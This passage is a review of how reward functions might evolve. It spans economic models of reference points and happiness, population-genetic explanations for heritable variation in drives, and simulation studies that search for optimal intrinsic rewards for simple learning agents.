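An even steeper function is better. Suppose the best action yields 50 fruits on average, and luck gives the harvest a standard deviation of 5. Let happiness be 1 for a harvest of at least 50 and 0 for anything less. The best action then has a 50% chance of producing happiness, and an action that averages 49 fruits has a 42% chance. The forager can notice this difference of 0.08, and can detect shortfalls as small as about 0.6 of a fruit. Rayo and Becker proved that a single step is optimal under their assumptions. It gives full happiness for every harvest that is more likely under the best action than under a slightly worse one, and none for the rest. A smoother curve is better if the forager has information about the achievable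 harvest that evolution could not build into the function.

The scale of rewards matters a great deal here because the forager confuses actions that feel too similar, although it made no difference to a learner that always chose the best action.

The step works only if it is close to the harvest that the best action would bring, so it has to move as conditions change. Past harvests and other people's harvests are both evidence of those conditions. In one of Rayo and Becker's cases, the best reference point is the forager's own last harvest plus the change in the group's average. If the forager gathered 50 fruits last season and the group's average has risen from 48 to 58, the reference point is 60. A harvest of 55 is then disappointing, although it beats last season's. The model explains why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others. Researchers have since studied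 both effects in simulated learners. *Adaptive utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2023) added a simple mechanism by which utility could adjust to the available rewards in real time.

If good choices today only raise tomorrow's reference point, a person who looks ahead may have little reason to make them. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, studied this problem with a model of two successive choices. *Decision utility* is the happiness that a person expects when choosing, and *experienced utility* is what the person feels afterwards. In one version of the model, the reference point adjusts so completely that expected happiness in the second period is ½ no matter what the person did in the first. Someone who foresaw this would have no incentive to choose well in the first period, so people who fail to foresee it make better choices and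 have higher fitness.

Robson and Samuelson use this to explain why people expect to be much happier in California, although Californians are no happier than other Americans. The explanation works best for choices people seldom repeat, because a learner that corrected its predictions after every reward would gradually lose the illusion about choices it made often.

### Missing information or limits on learning?

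In Samuelson and Swinkels' account, rewards for eating make up for knowledge the individual lacks. Another explanation is that offspring are too rare to learn from. In Robson and Robalino's example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these odds reversed. An individual that tries each option once and then commits to the one that produced more offspring, tossing a coin after a tie, picks A only two thirds of the time. It would need about a dozen trials of each to be right 95% of the time. An individual that inherits a preference for A chooses correctly from the start.

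The two explanations overlap, since slow learning is one reason individuals lack information. They differ when the limit is on computation, as it was for the short-sighted agent in the corridor. The accept-or-reject model can describe this agent too, as one that estimates no difference between forward and back when forward is better. But more information about the corridor would not help the agent unless it could also plan further or had a better reward.

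Learning also affects which dangers should be frightening from birth. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite with a mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 eaters and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier per encounter, but survivors learn to avoid it after one meal. People crossing the swamp get no such warning before a fatal bite, and someone who crossed it 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of dying. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than an inborn fear of the mushroom, because someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe may die before learning otherwise.

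### What the models assume

All these models derive the best reward function and assume that selection reaches it. That assumption is reasonable within the models, because fitness has a single peak that selection can reach through small improvements. Rayo and Becker acknowledge that, in general, evolution may stop at a lower peak. This seems more likely for an animal with many interacting drives than for a forager with one.

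It is also hard to know whether our ancestors faced the problems these models describe. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, grants for the sake of argument that the best alternative wins, but objects that Robson's earlier models came with no evidence that they did. Samuelson and Swinkels' model has a similar weakness, because nobody can measure how far our ancestors underestimated the value of eating, and almost any observed reward would be optimal for some pattern of errors.

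Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, simulated the accept-or-reject model. They agree that rewards fill gaps in prediction, but accuse the economists of concluding that rewards are unrelated to the fitness value of actions. This is somewhat unfair, because Samuelson and Swinkels expect actions with a large expected value to carry large rewards. The simulation's more useful result is that rewards depend on evolutionary history. Agents that initially underrated an action evolved an average reward of 0.63 for it when rewards and predictions evolved together from the start, and 0.84 when predictions began to evolve 150 steps later.

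The chances of success stayed fixed throughout each run, so all rewards above a certain level led to the same choice, and selection on choices could not distinguish between them. The size of the evolved reward is therefore weak evidence of the size of the gap it was supposed to fill, and individuals could inherit different rewards above that level without any effect on fitness.

The economists' models otherwise explain little about inherited differences. Rayo and Becker describe a single representative agent. Robson and Samuelson allow many types at first, but assume that a type's fitness does not depend on how common the others are, so the fittest type takes over. Robson and Samuelson (2026), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, likewise expect the preferences with the highest growth rate to spread through almost the whole population.

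The models show that individuals can differ in what they find rewarding without having inherited different reward functions. Two foragers may share a rule for setting the reference point, but if one is used to 40 fruits and the other to 60, a harvest of 50 will please only the first. Individuals can also behave alike despite having inherited different reward functions. If one rat underrates eating by 0.1 and another by 0.3, and each has inherited a reward that exactly makes up for its error, the two will eat on the same occasions.

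## Genetic theory: why selection leaves drives variable

Most measured traits have a narrow-sense heritability between 0.1 and 0.6, although the optimal rewards problem and the economists' models suggest that selection should make all members of a species alike. Both point to one best reward function for a given kind of learner. Selection acts alongside mutation, which adds new gene variants in every generation, and chance, which makes some variants more common and others rarer. The success of a variant may also depend on where its carriers live and on what the other animals around them are like.

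In 2007 Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller applied the main genetic explanations to human personality. They attributed differences in intelligence to a balance between mutation and selection, and differences in personality traits to *balancing selection*, selection that actively keeps several variants in a population. In their reply to critics, *Evolution, Genes, and Inter-disciplinary Personality Research* (2007), they call this an initial working model. Personality traits are broader than drives, because they also reflect abilities and learning, but the same genetic theory applies to both.

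### Weak selection near the optimum

Let w be the strength of a rat's drive for novelty and w\* the best strength. Under *stabilising selection*, fitness falls on both sides of w\*. The standard formula is

W = exp(−(w − w\*)² / 2ω²)

W is fitness relative to that of a rat with the ideal drive, and ω is the width of the peak. The larger ω is, the less a given departure from the ideal reduces fitness.

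Suppose that ω and w\* are both 1, and the drives of a rat population follow a bell curve around w\* with a standard deviation of 0.2. A rat one standard deviation from the optimum has a fitness of exp(−0.02), or 0.98. The population's average fitness is 1/√(1 + 0.2²), also 0.98, so the variation lowers it by about 2%. The differences between rats are still easy to see. A rat two standard deviations above the optimum has a drive of 1.4 and one equally far below has a drive of 0.6, but each loses only about 8% of its fitness.

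Selection on a single gene variant is far weaker. A variant that adds 0.01 to the drive helps rats below the optimum and harms rats above it. If the population is centred on the optimum, these effects cancel except for an average loss of 0.01²/2ω², or one offspring in 20,000. When selection is this weak, chance affects whether a variant spreads or disappears about as much as selection does. Simons, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Simple scaling laws control the genetic architectures of human complex traits*, inferred that this is true of most mutations affecting 95 human traits, although only one of the traits was behavioural.

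If this explanation is right, animals with average drives should do slightly better than those at either extreme, but the difference will be hard to detect. If the standard deviation of lifetime offspring number equals its mean, researchers would need roughly 40,000 animals in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference. *Female chronotype is not related to annual and lifetime reproductive success* (2025) compared female songbirds that became active anywhere from two hours before sunrise to an hour and a half after it. The earliest and latest birds reproduced as successfully as the average ones. This result could mean that the fitness peak is broad or that the trait has no effect on fitness.

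### Selective neutrality

If neither a drive nor the genes behind it affected fitness, only chance would remove genetic variation. The genetic variance would settle at 2NV, where N is the effective population size (the number of breeding animals in an idealised population that loses variation to chance at the same rate) and V is the variance that mutation adds each generation. According to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (2010), V is typically about 0.1% of the non-genetic variance. With N = 250, the genetic variance is 2 × 250 × 0.001 = 0.5 times the non-genetic variance, so the heritability is 0.5/1.5, or one third. With N = 10,000, the heritability is 95%.

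Heritability does not follow population size in this way, which counts against neutrality as a general explanation. So does the finding from genome data that rare variants tend to have larger effects than common ones. Koch and Sunyaev (2021), in *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation*, explain that selection keeps variants with large effects rare, whereas neutral variants would show no relationship between rarity and effect size. The drive itself could still be neutral, because selection may be acting on the variants' other effects. *The evolution of personality disorders* (2023) rejects neutrality for personality more directly, because personality is related to survival, mating and reproduction in many species.

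### Mutation–selection balance

Mutation can maintain variation even when selection steadily removes it. Suppose that each copy of a gene mutates with probability μ per generation, and that a mutation changes the drive by a. Selection acts against the mutation with strength s = a²/2ω², the cost calculated above. The mutation becomes commoner until selection removes copies as fast as new ones arise, at a frequency of about μ/s = 2μω²/a². The gene then contributes about 2a² times this frequency to the variance, which is 4μω². The size of the effect has cancelled out, because selection keeps mutations with larger effects proportionally rarer. For L genes the total is

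genetic variance ≈ 4Lμω²

The predicted genetic variance is often too small. If the non-genetic variance is 1, ω² has a standard value of 20, and each gene-sized stretch of fruit-fly DNA has a mutation rate of 6.6 per million, then a hundred genes give a genetic variance of 0.053 and a heritability of 0.05. *Spontaneous mutations and the origin and maintenance of quantitative genetic variation* (2016) calculated that a heritability of one half would require mutations at 1.9 million positions in the fly's DNA to affect the trait, and judged this implausible. Those positions would make up about 1.6% of the gene-rich part of the genome. That share looks less extreme now that Zhu, Simons and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints*, have estimated that mutations at 1.3% of the genome typically affect a human trait related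 to the brain.

The formula also assumes that the optimum never moves. Bertram and Shafiei (2026), in *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation*, move it by a random step each generation. The steps have a standard deviation of about 3% of the trait's non-genetic standard deviation. When the population lags behind the optimum, mutations that shift the trait toward it are briefly beneficial and become common. The fixed-optimum figures below come from the formula, and the moving-optimum figures are averages from their simulations.

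| Genes | ω² | Heritability, fixed optimum | Heritability, moving optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Human optima have probably moved. In *Out of the Armchair*, Bates (2007) objected that Penke and colleagues treated human evolution as if it had reached a steady state. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026) found that the combination of genetic variants that raises body fat today declined by about one standard deviation over ten thousand years. Some of those variants probably affect appetite, but the decline does not show that selection acted on appetite itself.

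If mutation–selection balance maintains variation in a trait, inbreeding should shift that trait in the harmful direction. Many harmful mutations have little effect unless a person inherits a copy from each parent, which happens more often when the parents are related. Verweij, Yang and colleagues (2012) tested this prediction in more than 8,000 people in *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality*. More inbred people had less socially desirable scores on three of four personality dimensions. Common variants explained only 7.2% of the differences in personality on average, whereas family studies attribute about 30% to all genetic influences, suggesting that rare variants might account for much of the remaining genetic influence.

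Both results favour mutation–selection balance over the balancing selection that Penke and colleagues proposed for personality, but neither is decisive. Power and Pluess (2015), in *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, found larger contributions from common variants, 15% for neuroticism and 21% for openness. Common variants do not prove balancing selection either, because weak selection allows variants to become common by chance. Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, repeated the inbreeding test in about 7,800 Americans. People with more matching stretches of DNA were less open, but only by about 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of matching. The associations with extraversion and neuroticism were not significant. Social desirability is also a doubtful measure of fitness, and Fieder and Huber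 suggest that low openness may have been useful where disease or conflict made strangers dangerous.

### Frequency-dependent selection

Selection can also preserve variation by favouring whichever type is rare. Suppose a share p of the rats have a strong drive to explore. They raise 6 − 4p offspring each, which falls as p rises because explorers compete for the same new feeding places. Rats with a weak drive stay at home and raise 3. When half the rats explore, explorers raise 4 offspring and become more common, but when 90% explore, they raise 2.4 and become rarer. The population settles at 75% explorers, where both types raise 3.

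The best evidence would come from an experiment that changed the proportions of the two types and found that each did better when rare. Observing a settled population is not enough, because both types then have the same fitness, as they would if the drive were neutral. The songbird study mentions the possibility that waking early increases fitness only while most other birds wake late.

Frequency dependence alone does not require inherited differences. The feeding places would be just as crowded if every rat explored on three days out of four. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (2026) also points out that selection can maintain several types of animal without maintaining several variants of a gene.

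### Selection that differs between places and years

Suppose strong-drive rats leave twice as many offspring as weak-drive rats in wet conditions and half as many in dry ones. If half the habitat is wet and half dry, and each half supplies the same number of young, either type multiplies by an average of (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25 when it is rare, so neither disappears. If the whole habitat instead alternates between wet and dry years, a rare type doubles its share one year and halves it the next. It gains nothing from being rare, and chance eventually eliminates one type.

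Conditions that change from year to year can still raise heritability. In Bertram and Shafiei's simulations, the moving optimum helped new mutations spread without protecting any particular variant. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* (2013) adds that balancing selection needs a moderate amount of environmental variation. In very stable conditions selection favours a single type, and in very changeable ones it favours animals that adjust their behaviour.

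If varying selection maintains differences in drives, it should favour different drives in different places or at different times. To test for differences between places, Nguyen and Johnson (2025), in *Personality variation in a marine snail and heterogeneous selection in natural populations*, measured exploration and risk taking in snails, then transported the snails to measure selection in the wild. Detecting changes in selection over time requires many years of records from one population. *Evolutionary quantitative genetics of behavioral responses to handling in a wild passerine* (2014) found selection on the behaviour of blue tits but no sign that this selection fluctuated.

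### Genes with opposed effects

A gene variant may improve one part of fitness and harm another. Suppose that rats with two copies of a variant have a strong novelty drive, a fertility of 1 and a survival of 0.8, while rats without it have a fertility of 0.8 and a survival of 1. Total fitness, which is fertility times survival, is 0.8 in both cases. If rats with one copy are halfway between the two on both measures, their fitness is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Because this is slightly higher, selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population.

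This balance is delicate. If survival with two copies were 0.7, fitness would be 0.7 with two copies, 0.765 with one and 0.8 with none, and the variant would disappear. The balance is more robust when one copy brings most of the benefit and little of the harm. A geneticist would look for variants that raise one component of fitness and lower another. *Characterizing the detectable and invisible fractions of genomic loci under balancing selection* (2026) also predicts that variants under strong balancing selection will last much longer than neutral ones if neither version is rare, sometimes persisting after one species splits into two.

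Mutations that affect several traits can also make a drive appear to be under selection when it isn't. Animals with extreme drives may carry more mutations than average, and those mutations may harm their health. Animals with average drives would then have the most offspring even if the drive itself had no effect on fitness. Koch and Sunyaev call this *apparent* stabilising selection.

Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, still favoured balancing selection for most personality traits and suggested that people help maintain it by seeking environments that suit them. Several of these processes may affect the same drive, and none of the human tests described here separates them cleanly.

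### Heritability and the strength of selection

The table above shows why heritability is a poor measure of how strongly selection acted on a drive. With a fixed optimum, a trait affected by 1,000 genes has a heritability of 0.12 when ω² is 5, while a trait affected by 100 genes has a heritability of 0.05 when ω² is 20. The first trait is more heritable despite stronger selection, because mutation has more genes to alter. Low heritability could equally result from a trait having few genes or from a very varied environment.

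Zhu and colleagues found something similar in human data. Mutations that affect brain-related traits were under stronger selection than mutations that affect other traits, but the two groups of traits did not differ significantly in heritability. They warn that selection may not be acting on the measured traits themselves, as the same mutations could do harm by disturbing brain development.

### What this implies for optimal rewards

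Two further predictions follow from combining this genetic theory with the optimal rewards problem. They are inferences, not established findings.

First, variation should build up wherever different reward functions produce the same behaviour. If rats always take the action they value most, changing the overall scale of their rewards does not change what they do. Selection therefore cannot act on the scale, and mutations that change only the scale would accumulate unless they had other effects. Such rats could inherit large differences in the strength of their reward signals. Selection would limit these differences in animals whose choices are partly random.

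Second, drives should match inherited limits. In the corridor, the bonus for new cells helped only agents with intermediate foresight. If rats inherit different amounts of foresight, the best novelty drive may differ too, and selection should favour certain combinations of drive and foresight. More foresight could favour a stronger or a weaker novelty drive, depending on whether the rats' foresight varied near the bottom or the top of the range.

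The resulting correlation may be very small. Suppose the best drive rises by one unit for each unit of short-sightedness, both traits have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are entirely heritable, and ω is 1. If the traits start out unrelated, one generation of selection produces a correlation of 1/26, or about 0.04. Sexual reproduction then halves it in the offspring if the genes are on different chromosomes. With selection in every generation, the correlation among newborns settles at about 0.04. A closer match would require stronger selection, genes that affect both traits, or a mechanism that adjusts each animal's drive to its limits during development.

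Psychologists have proposed such a mechanism for extraversion. On this theory, people become extraverted if they are strong, attractive or intelligent, so extraversion is heritable only because those other traits are. Zietsch (2015), in *Individual differences as the output of evolved calibration mechanisms*, argues that the evidence is weak. Among 1,659 twins, extraversion was unrelated to height, body mass index or intelligence, and genetic differences in facial attractiveness did not explain a significant part of the differences in extraversion. Zietsch also notes that nobody has shown introversion to be the better strategy for weak or unattractive people.

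Some studies find that attractive people are more extraverted, but Zietsch offers the simpler explanation that others treat them better, so they learn that approaching people is rewarding. In reinforcement learning terms, they would have learned different values from the same reward function. Most of these studies concern looks and strength, not limits on learning, so they do not directly test whether drives match such limits. Intelligence comes closest to such a limit, but it does not correlate with extraversion, which gives the prediction no support. A better test would measure foresight or memory separately from the drive and check whether animals with the predicted combinations of ability and drive leave more offspring.

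## Computer experiments that search for the best reward for a single learner

Researchers have applied the definition of the optimal reward directly in small simulated worlds. The designer searches for the best reward function, usually by trying nearly every candidate, although some experiments evolve the reward functions instead.

### Learning to open boxes before they hold food

Singh and colleagues built a world of 36 cells, divided into four rooms with gaps in the walls between them. Two of the four corners held a box. The boxes stayed in place throughout an agent's life, but their corners varied from one life to the next. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stood half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat on that step because the box then opened fully and the food escaped. At each step, an open box had a 10% chance of closing, which restocked it. Each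 meal added 1 to fitness and ended the agent's hunger for one step.

The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. Each number is an estimate of the return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. The agent had no map and did not plan. It usually took the action with the highest number and occasionally took a random one.

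The reward could depend on the agent's hunger and on whether each box was closed, half-open or open, but not on the agent's position. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 such reward functions. They tested each one with a coarse range of learning rates and amounts of random action, and kept its best score. Otherwise, a reward function might have scored highest only because it made up for badly chosen settings.

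In the *constant* condition, closed boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the *step* condition, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so no agent could gain fitness during that half. The table shows the best reward function for each condition beside the best fitness-based one, which could depend only on whether the agent had just eaten or was hungry.

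| State of the agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
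| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward function gave a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when a box stood half-open, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. In the step condition, every hungry state had a negative reward, but opening a box raised it from −0.05 to −0.01 for one step. Opening a box was therefore more rewarding than anything else a hungry agent could do.

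This helped in the step condition because Q-learning stores estimates of the long-run reward each action will lead to. With the fitness-based reward, every step in the first half earned −0.01 whatever the agent did, so all its estimates drifted towards the same value, −1, and gave it no reason to prefer a box to a bare wall. When food appeared, it still had to learn how to reach the boxes and open them. The agent with the best reward had already learned this and could start eating almost immediately. Singh and colleagues (2009) report that this agent gained fitness at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onwards, while the fitness-based agent started slowly and sped up. A learner that built a map of its surroundings might have needed the extra reward less, since it could have recorded where the boxes were without finding them rewarding.

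The best reward also made the agent run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes 10 steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box is usually shorter, so an agent that keeps moving eats more than one that waits. The fitness-based agent mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open for even longer but spent too little time eating. Singh and colleagues chose the 10% chance of closing so that moving between the boxes would get the agent more food. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for handling objects can be useful, but not how often it would be useful in natural environments.

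### A planner that kept returning to an empty corridor

The second world in the 2010 paper had nine cells, in three corridors joined at their left ends. A worm lay at the right end of one corridor. After the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the right end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only when both were in the same cell.

This agent recorded what followed each of its actions and used the records to plan, with no limit on how far ahead it looked. But it planned as if its current position, its hunger and whether its cell held a worm were the only relevant information, so it could not take into account which corridors it had just found empty.

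In 10,000 steps, the agent ate an average of 1.1 worms with the fitness-based reward, 60.5 when it moved at random, and 408.7 with the best reward that the search found. The fitness-based agent did worse than random movement for the following reasons:

1. Before its first meal, no plan promises any reward. All plans tie, so the agent moves at random until it happens to find a worm and eats it.
2. Its records now show that entering this corridor's end can lead to a worm. They contain no such success for the other corridors, although the next worm is in one of them.
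3. The agent therefore goes back to where it ate. No worm can appear there until it has eaten somewhere else.
4. Each failed visit lowers its estimate of the chance of finding a worm, but never to zero. After 1 success and 99 failures the estimate is still 1%, and a trip to another corridor would only delay the meal it expects.

The alternative reward functions combined a reward for eating with a reward for doing something the agent had not done recently. The second part was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after 2 steps gives 0.5, and repeating it after 50 steps gives 0.98. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the second part, so taking an action the agent had not tried for a long time gave several times as much reward as eating. The agent's records were still misleading about where to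 find worms, but this reward outweighed the error and made the agent move through the corridors systematically. The reward for eating was still necessary, because without it the agent would have eaten only by accident.

The agent had to keep exploring throughout its life, because the worm kept moving and the agent could never learn to predict it. Engineers usually want exploration to fade once a learner knows its environment. Potential-based shaping could not have produced this persistent exploration, since an agent that plans without limit has the same best plan with or without shaping.

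Singh and colleagues expected systematic exploration to help, so they included the reward for neglected actions. The search found how heavily to weight this form of curiosity but did not discover it unaided.

### Better foresight and better memory

Sorg and colleagues used the same corridors to study foresight. They let the agent see the worm from anywhere but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. The agent may need to plan as many as 8 steps ahead for its plan to include eating the worm.

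They searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. As in the seven-cell corridor, the extra reward did not help at depth 0 or at depth 8 and above, and it helped most at intermediate depths. In some cases, an agent with the best reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with a reward for eating only. A designer could therefore have improved the agent by changing its reward, without the added computation of deeper planning, although finding that reward first required a search.

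Sorg and colleagues also returned to the hidden worm and added a benchmark, an agent that remembered which corridor ends it had visited since its last meal and planned accordingly. The averages come from runs of 200,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Poor memory, reward for eating only | 0.009 |
| Random movement | 6.0 |
| Poor memory, best reward | 74.5 |
| Adequate memory | 115.3 |

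The first agent ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, so living twenty times longer hardly helped it. The best reward brought the forgetful agent to 65% of the benchmark. This is a large improvement given that its memory and planning stayed the same, but remembering which corridors were empty worked even better.

All these worlds were built to expose a particular weakness, so Sorg and colleagues added a standard test that they had not designed, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. The usual reward is a penalty for each step until the arm succeeds. Adding a reward for the height of the tip reduced the total time needed for 50 successes, except when the learner's representation of the arm was too coarse to use the information. The benefit was therefore not limited to worlds the experimenters had built, although they again supplied the useful feature, height.

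### Evolving a program that computes reward

Trying every candidate reward function works only if there are few of them. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used *genetic programming* instead. This method scores a population of small programs, then makes new ones by altering and combining the more successful ones. Each program computed the reward for a Q-learning agent, and the program's score was the agent's fitness averaged over different environments.

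Niekum used the 2009 world in which an agent cannot eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues had tried 3,240 reward functions there. Many did better than the fitness-based ones, and every one that did penalised thirst. A penalty of 0.04 worked best, and only penalties in a narrow range around it gave an advantage. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for longer than the best one did, but they made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

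The evolved programs beat both the fitness-based reward and the winner of the 2009 search. When their inputs were only hunger and thirst, as in the earlier reward functions, they did better because they could use any number as a reward, whereas the earlier search had to choose from preset values. Programs that also received the agent's position did slightly better still, although they lagged for about the first ten generations. Adding two or four irrelevant random numbers to the inputs slowed progress only a little. This partly answers the objection that experimenters choose the features, since the search had to identify which inputs were useful.

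A fuller study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), found that searching for a reward function may be especially worthwhile when environments vary between lives, when they change during a life, and when lives are short. In a note on the paper, the bibliographer W. Langdon describes the gain as statistically significant but apparently slight in an unchanging world, and larger in changing worlds or when lives are short. This fits the theory, because a learner with enough time in a stable world can learn good behaviour from the fitness-based reward.

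Genetic programming resembles natural selection more closely than exhaustive search does, because it creates new candidates by modifying old ones. But it can test each reward function in many lives before keeping or discarding it, whereas an animal has only one life in which to reproduce.

### Expectations and comparisons

The previous experiments added rewards for particular events, such as opening a box. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked instead whether a learner benefits from judging each outcome against a standard. They used Q-learning agents with the reward

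w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward, such as 1 for being at the food and 0 in an empty cell. Q is the agent's current estimate for the action it has just taken, so the second term compares the outcome with what the agent expected. The third term compares the outcome with ρ, a fixed aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of the weights, varied the aspiration level and learning settings, and scored every agent on the task reward alone.

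The first three worlds had 49 cells. The table gives the average total task reward for the best agent of each type.

| World | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random cell after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

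Comparison helped because it subtracts a constant from every reward. With an aspiration level of 0.9, for example, an empty cell gives 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 before weighting. The subtraction makes agents explore, as the small hunger penalty did in the boxes world. Singh and colleagues would have called the comparison reward fitness-based, since they allowed such rewards to take any two values as long as eating earned the higher one. The result is therefore good evidence that the zero point of a reward function matters, but weaker evidence that it helps to reward anything besides fitness.

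Both terms helped when the food moved. If an agent stays at the food and always receives 1, its estimate for staying approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. An aspiration level of 0.95 reduces the reward to 0.05, so the estimate approaches only 5. When the food disappears, both estimates initially fall by the same amount per step, but the first starts twenty times as high, so that agent keeps waiting at the empty spot long after the other has left. The expectation term speeds up the change further by adding a penalty when the agent expects food and finds none.

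Comparison could also lead the agent to avoid food. In a larger world of 169 cells, Dubey and colleagues moved the agent to a random cell after each meal. An agent using comparison alone scored 103, and adding expectations raised the score to 130. To find out why, they simplified the world so that every meal sent the agent back to its starting area. The empty cells there gave a small negative reward at every visit, so their estimated value kept falling. Eventually the agent began to avoid the food because eating led back to the start, and it took three steps to reach the food from the neighbouring cell instead of one. The expectation term prevented this by giving the agent a positive reward when it expected a bad outcome at the start and received 0, which stopped the estimates from falling too far. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also helped.

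Dubey and colleagues treat the reward an agent receives as a crude measure of its happiness. By this measure, the most successful agents were often moderately unhappy. In one experiment, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with almost equal payoffs. They earned about 4,790 on average with or without comparison, but comparison lowered the reward they received. When the payoffs drifted continuously, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration level at every step, from 1.5 to about 26.5 over a life of 5,000 steps. An agent using this strategy earned 34,609, against 32,220 for one without comparison, while the reward it received kept falling.

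Rayo and Becker had also predicted a moving reference point, but they derived it from limits on how finely the brain can register happiness. Dubey and colleagues found an advantage without any such limits, so faster learning is a second possible reason for the same feature. However, the experimenters searched for a suitable aspiration level themselves, so the agents did not have to work one out. An aspiration level below zero would have made even empty cells rewarding, and the agent might never have looked for food.

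### Near-ties and unstable winners

Reporting a single winner can make the best reward function seem more distinctive than it is. In the first of Dubey and colleagues' worlds, the best agents of all four types that included comparison scored between 2,067 and 2,097, a spread that could easily be due to chance. In the corridors, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number did not change a planning agent's behavior, so Singh and colleagues searched only over the relative weights. Their winner therefore represents infinitely many equally good reward functions.

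Sorg and colleagues tested how precisely their best reward functions had to be tuned. In one world, the agent could not tell two cells of a dark room apart. In another, a fan blew it away from the worm it was meant to eat. Both problems made the agent's predictions unreliable in one place, and the best solution was to go around that place. The agent could be rewarded for eating, avoiding places where predictions often failed, and trying unfamiliar actions. The search found slightly different weights for these rewards in the two worlds. Sorg and colleagues then swapped the weights between the worlds and also tried a rounded version.

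| Reward function | Worms per 1,000 steps, dark room | Worms per 1,000 steps, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Rounded | 89.6 | 80.1 |

The exact weights hardly mattered here, whereas the thirst penalty worked only within a narrow range. Singh, Sorg and their colleagues did not report, for any of their experiments, how many reward functions performed within, say, 1% of the best. That number would help to predict inherited differences, because selection acts only weakly on differences between reward functions that are almost equally good.

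Changing the learner can affect which rewards work best more than changing the world does. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions in a modified version of the thirst world, then changed the learner and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.07 when the discount changed from 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. One reward function led to about 13,000 meals during training with a discount of 0.99 and about 94,000 with 0.8. Each score in the rankings averaged only ten agents, so noise probably lowered the correlations, but 1,000 further runs confirmed the difference in meals.

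The best reward functions in that study also weaken the case for the thirst penalty. With a discount of 0.99, the best one gave 0.5 for every step without hunger and −0.05 for every other step, regardless of thirst. For two newer learning algorithms, the best of a smaller set of reward functions gave 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Booth and colleagues trained their Q-learning agents for 400,000 steps, compared with a lifetime of 75,000 in the 2009 experiment. The longer training may have left less for an extra reward to improve. These results make it risky to infer an animal's best reward function from a simulation of a different learner.

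Luck can also exaggerate a winner's advantage. In Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), for example, all three finalists from one search method scored lower when retested. But luck cannot explain the largest differences in the corridors. Sorg and colleagues ran new tests there after the search, and the best reward still yielded thousands of times as many worms as the fitness-based one.

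These experiments show that a reward for something other than fitness can be best for a limited learner. They don't show that evolution would find such a reward, because a population has to start from the reward functions it already has. In the 2009 thirst world, a mutation that added a mild dislike of thirst could have spread, but one that added a strong dislike would probably have disappeared, even though both made the agent seek water.

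## Simulated populations that inherit their rewards

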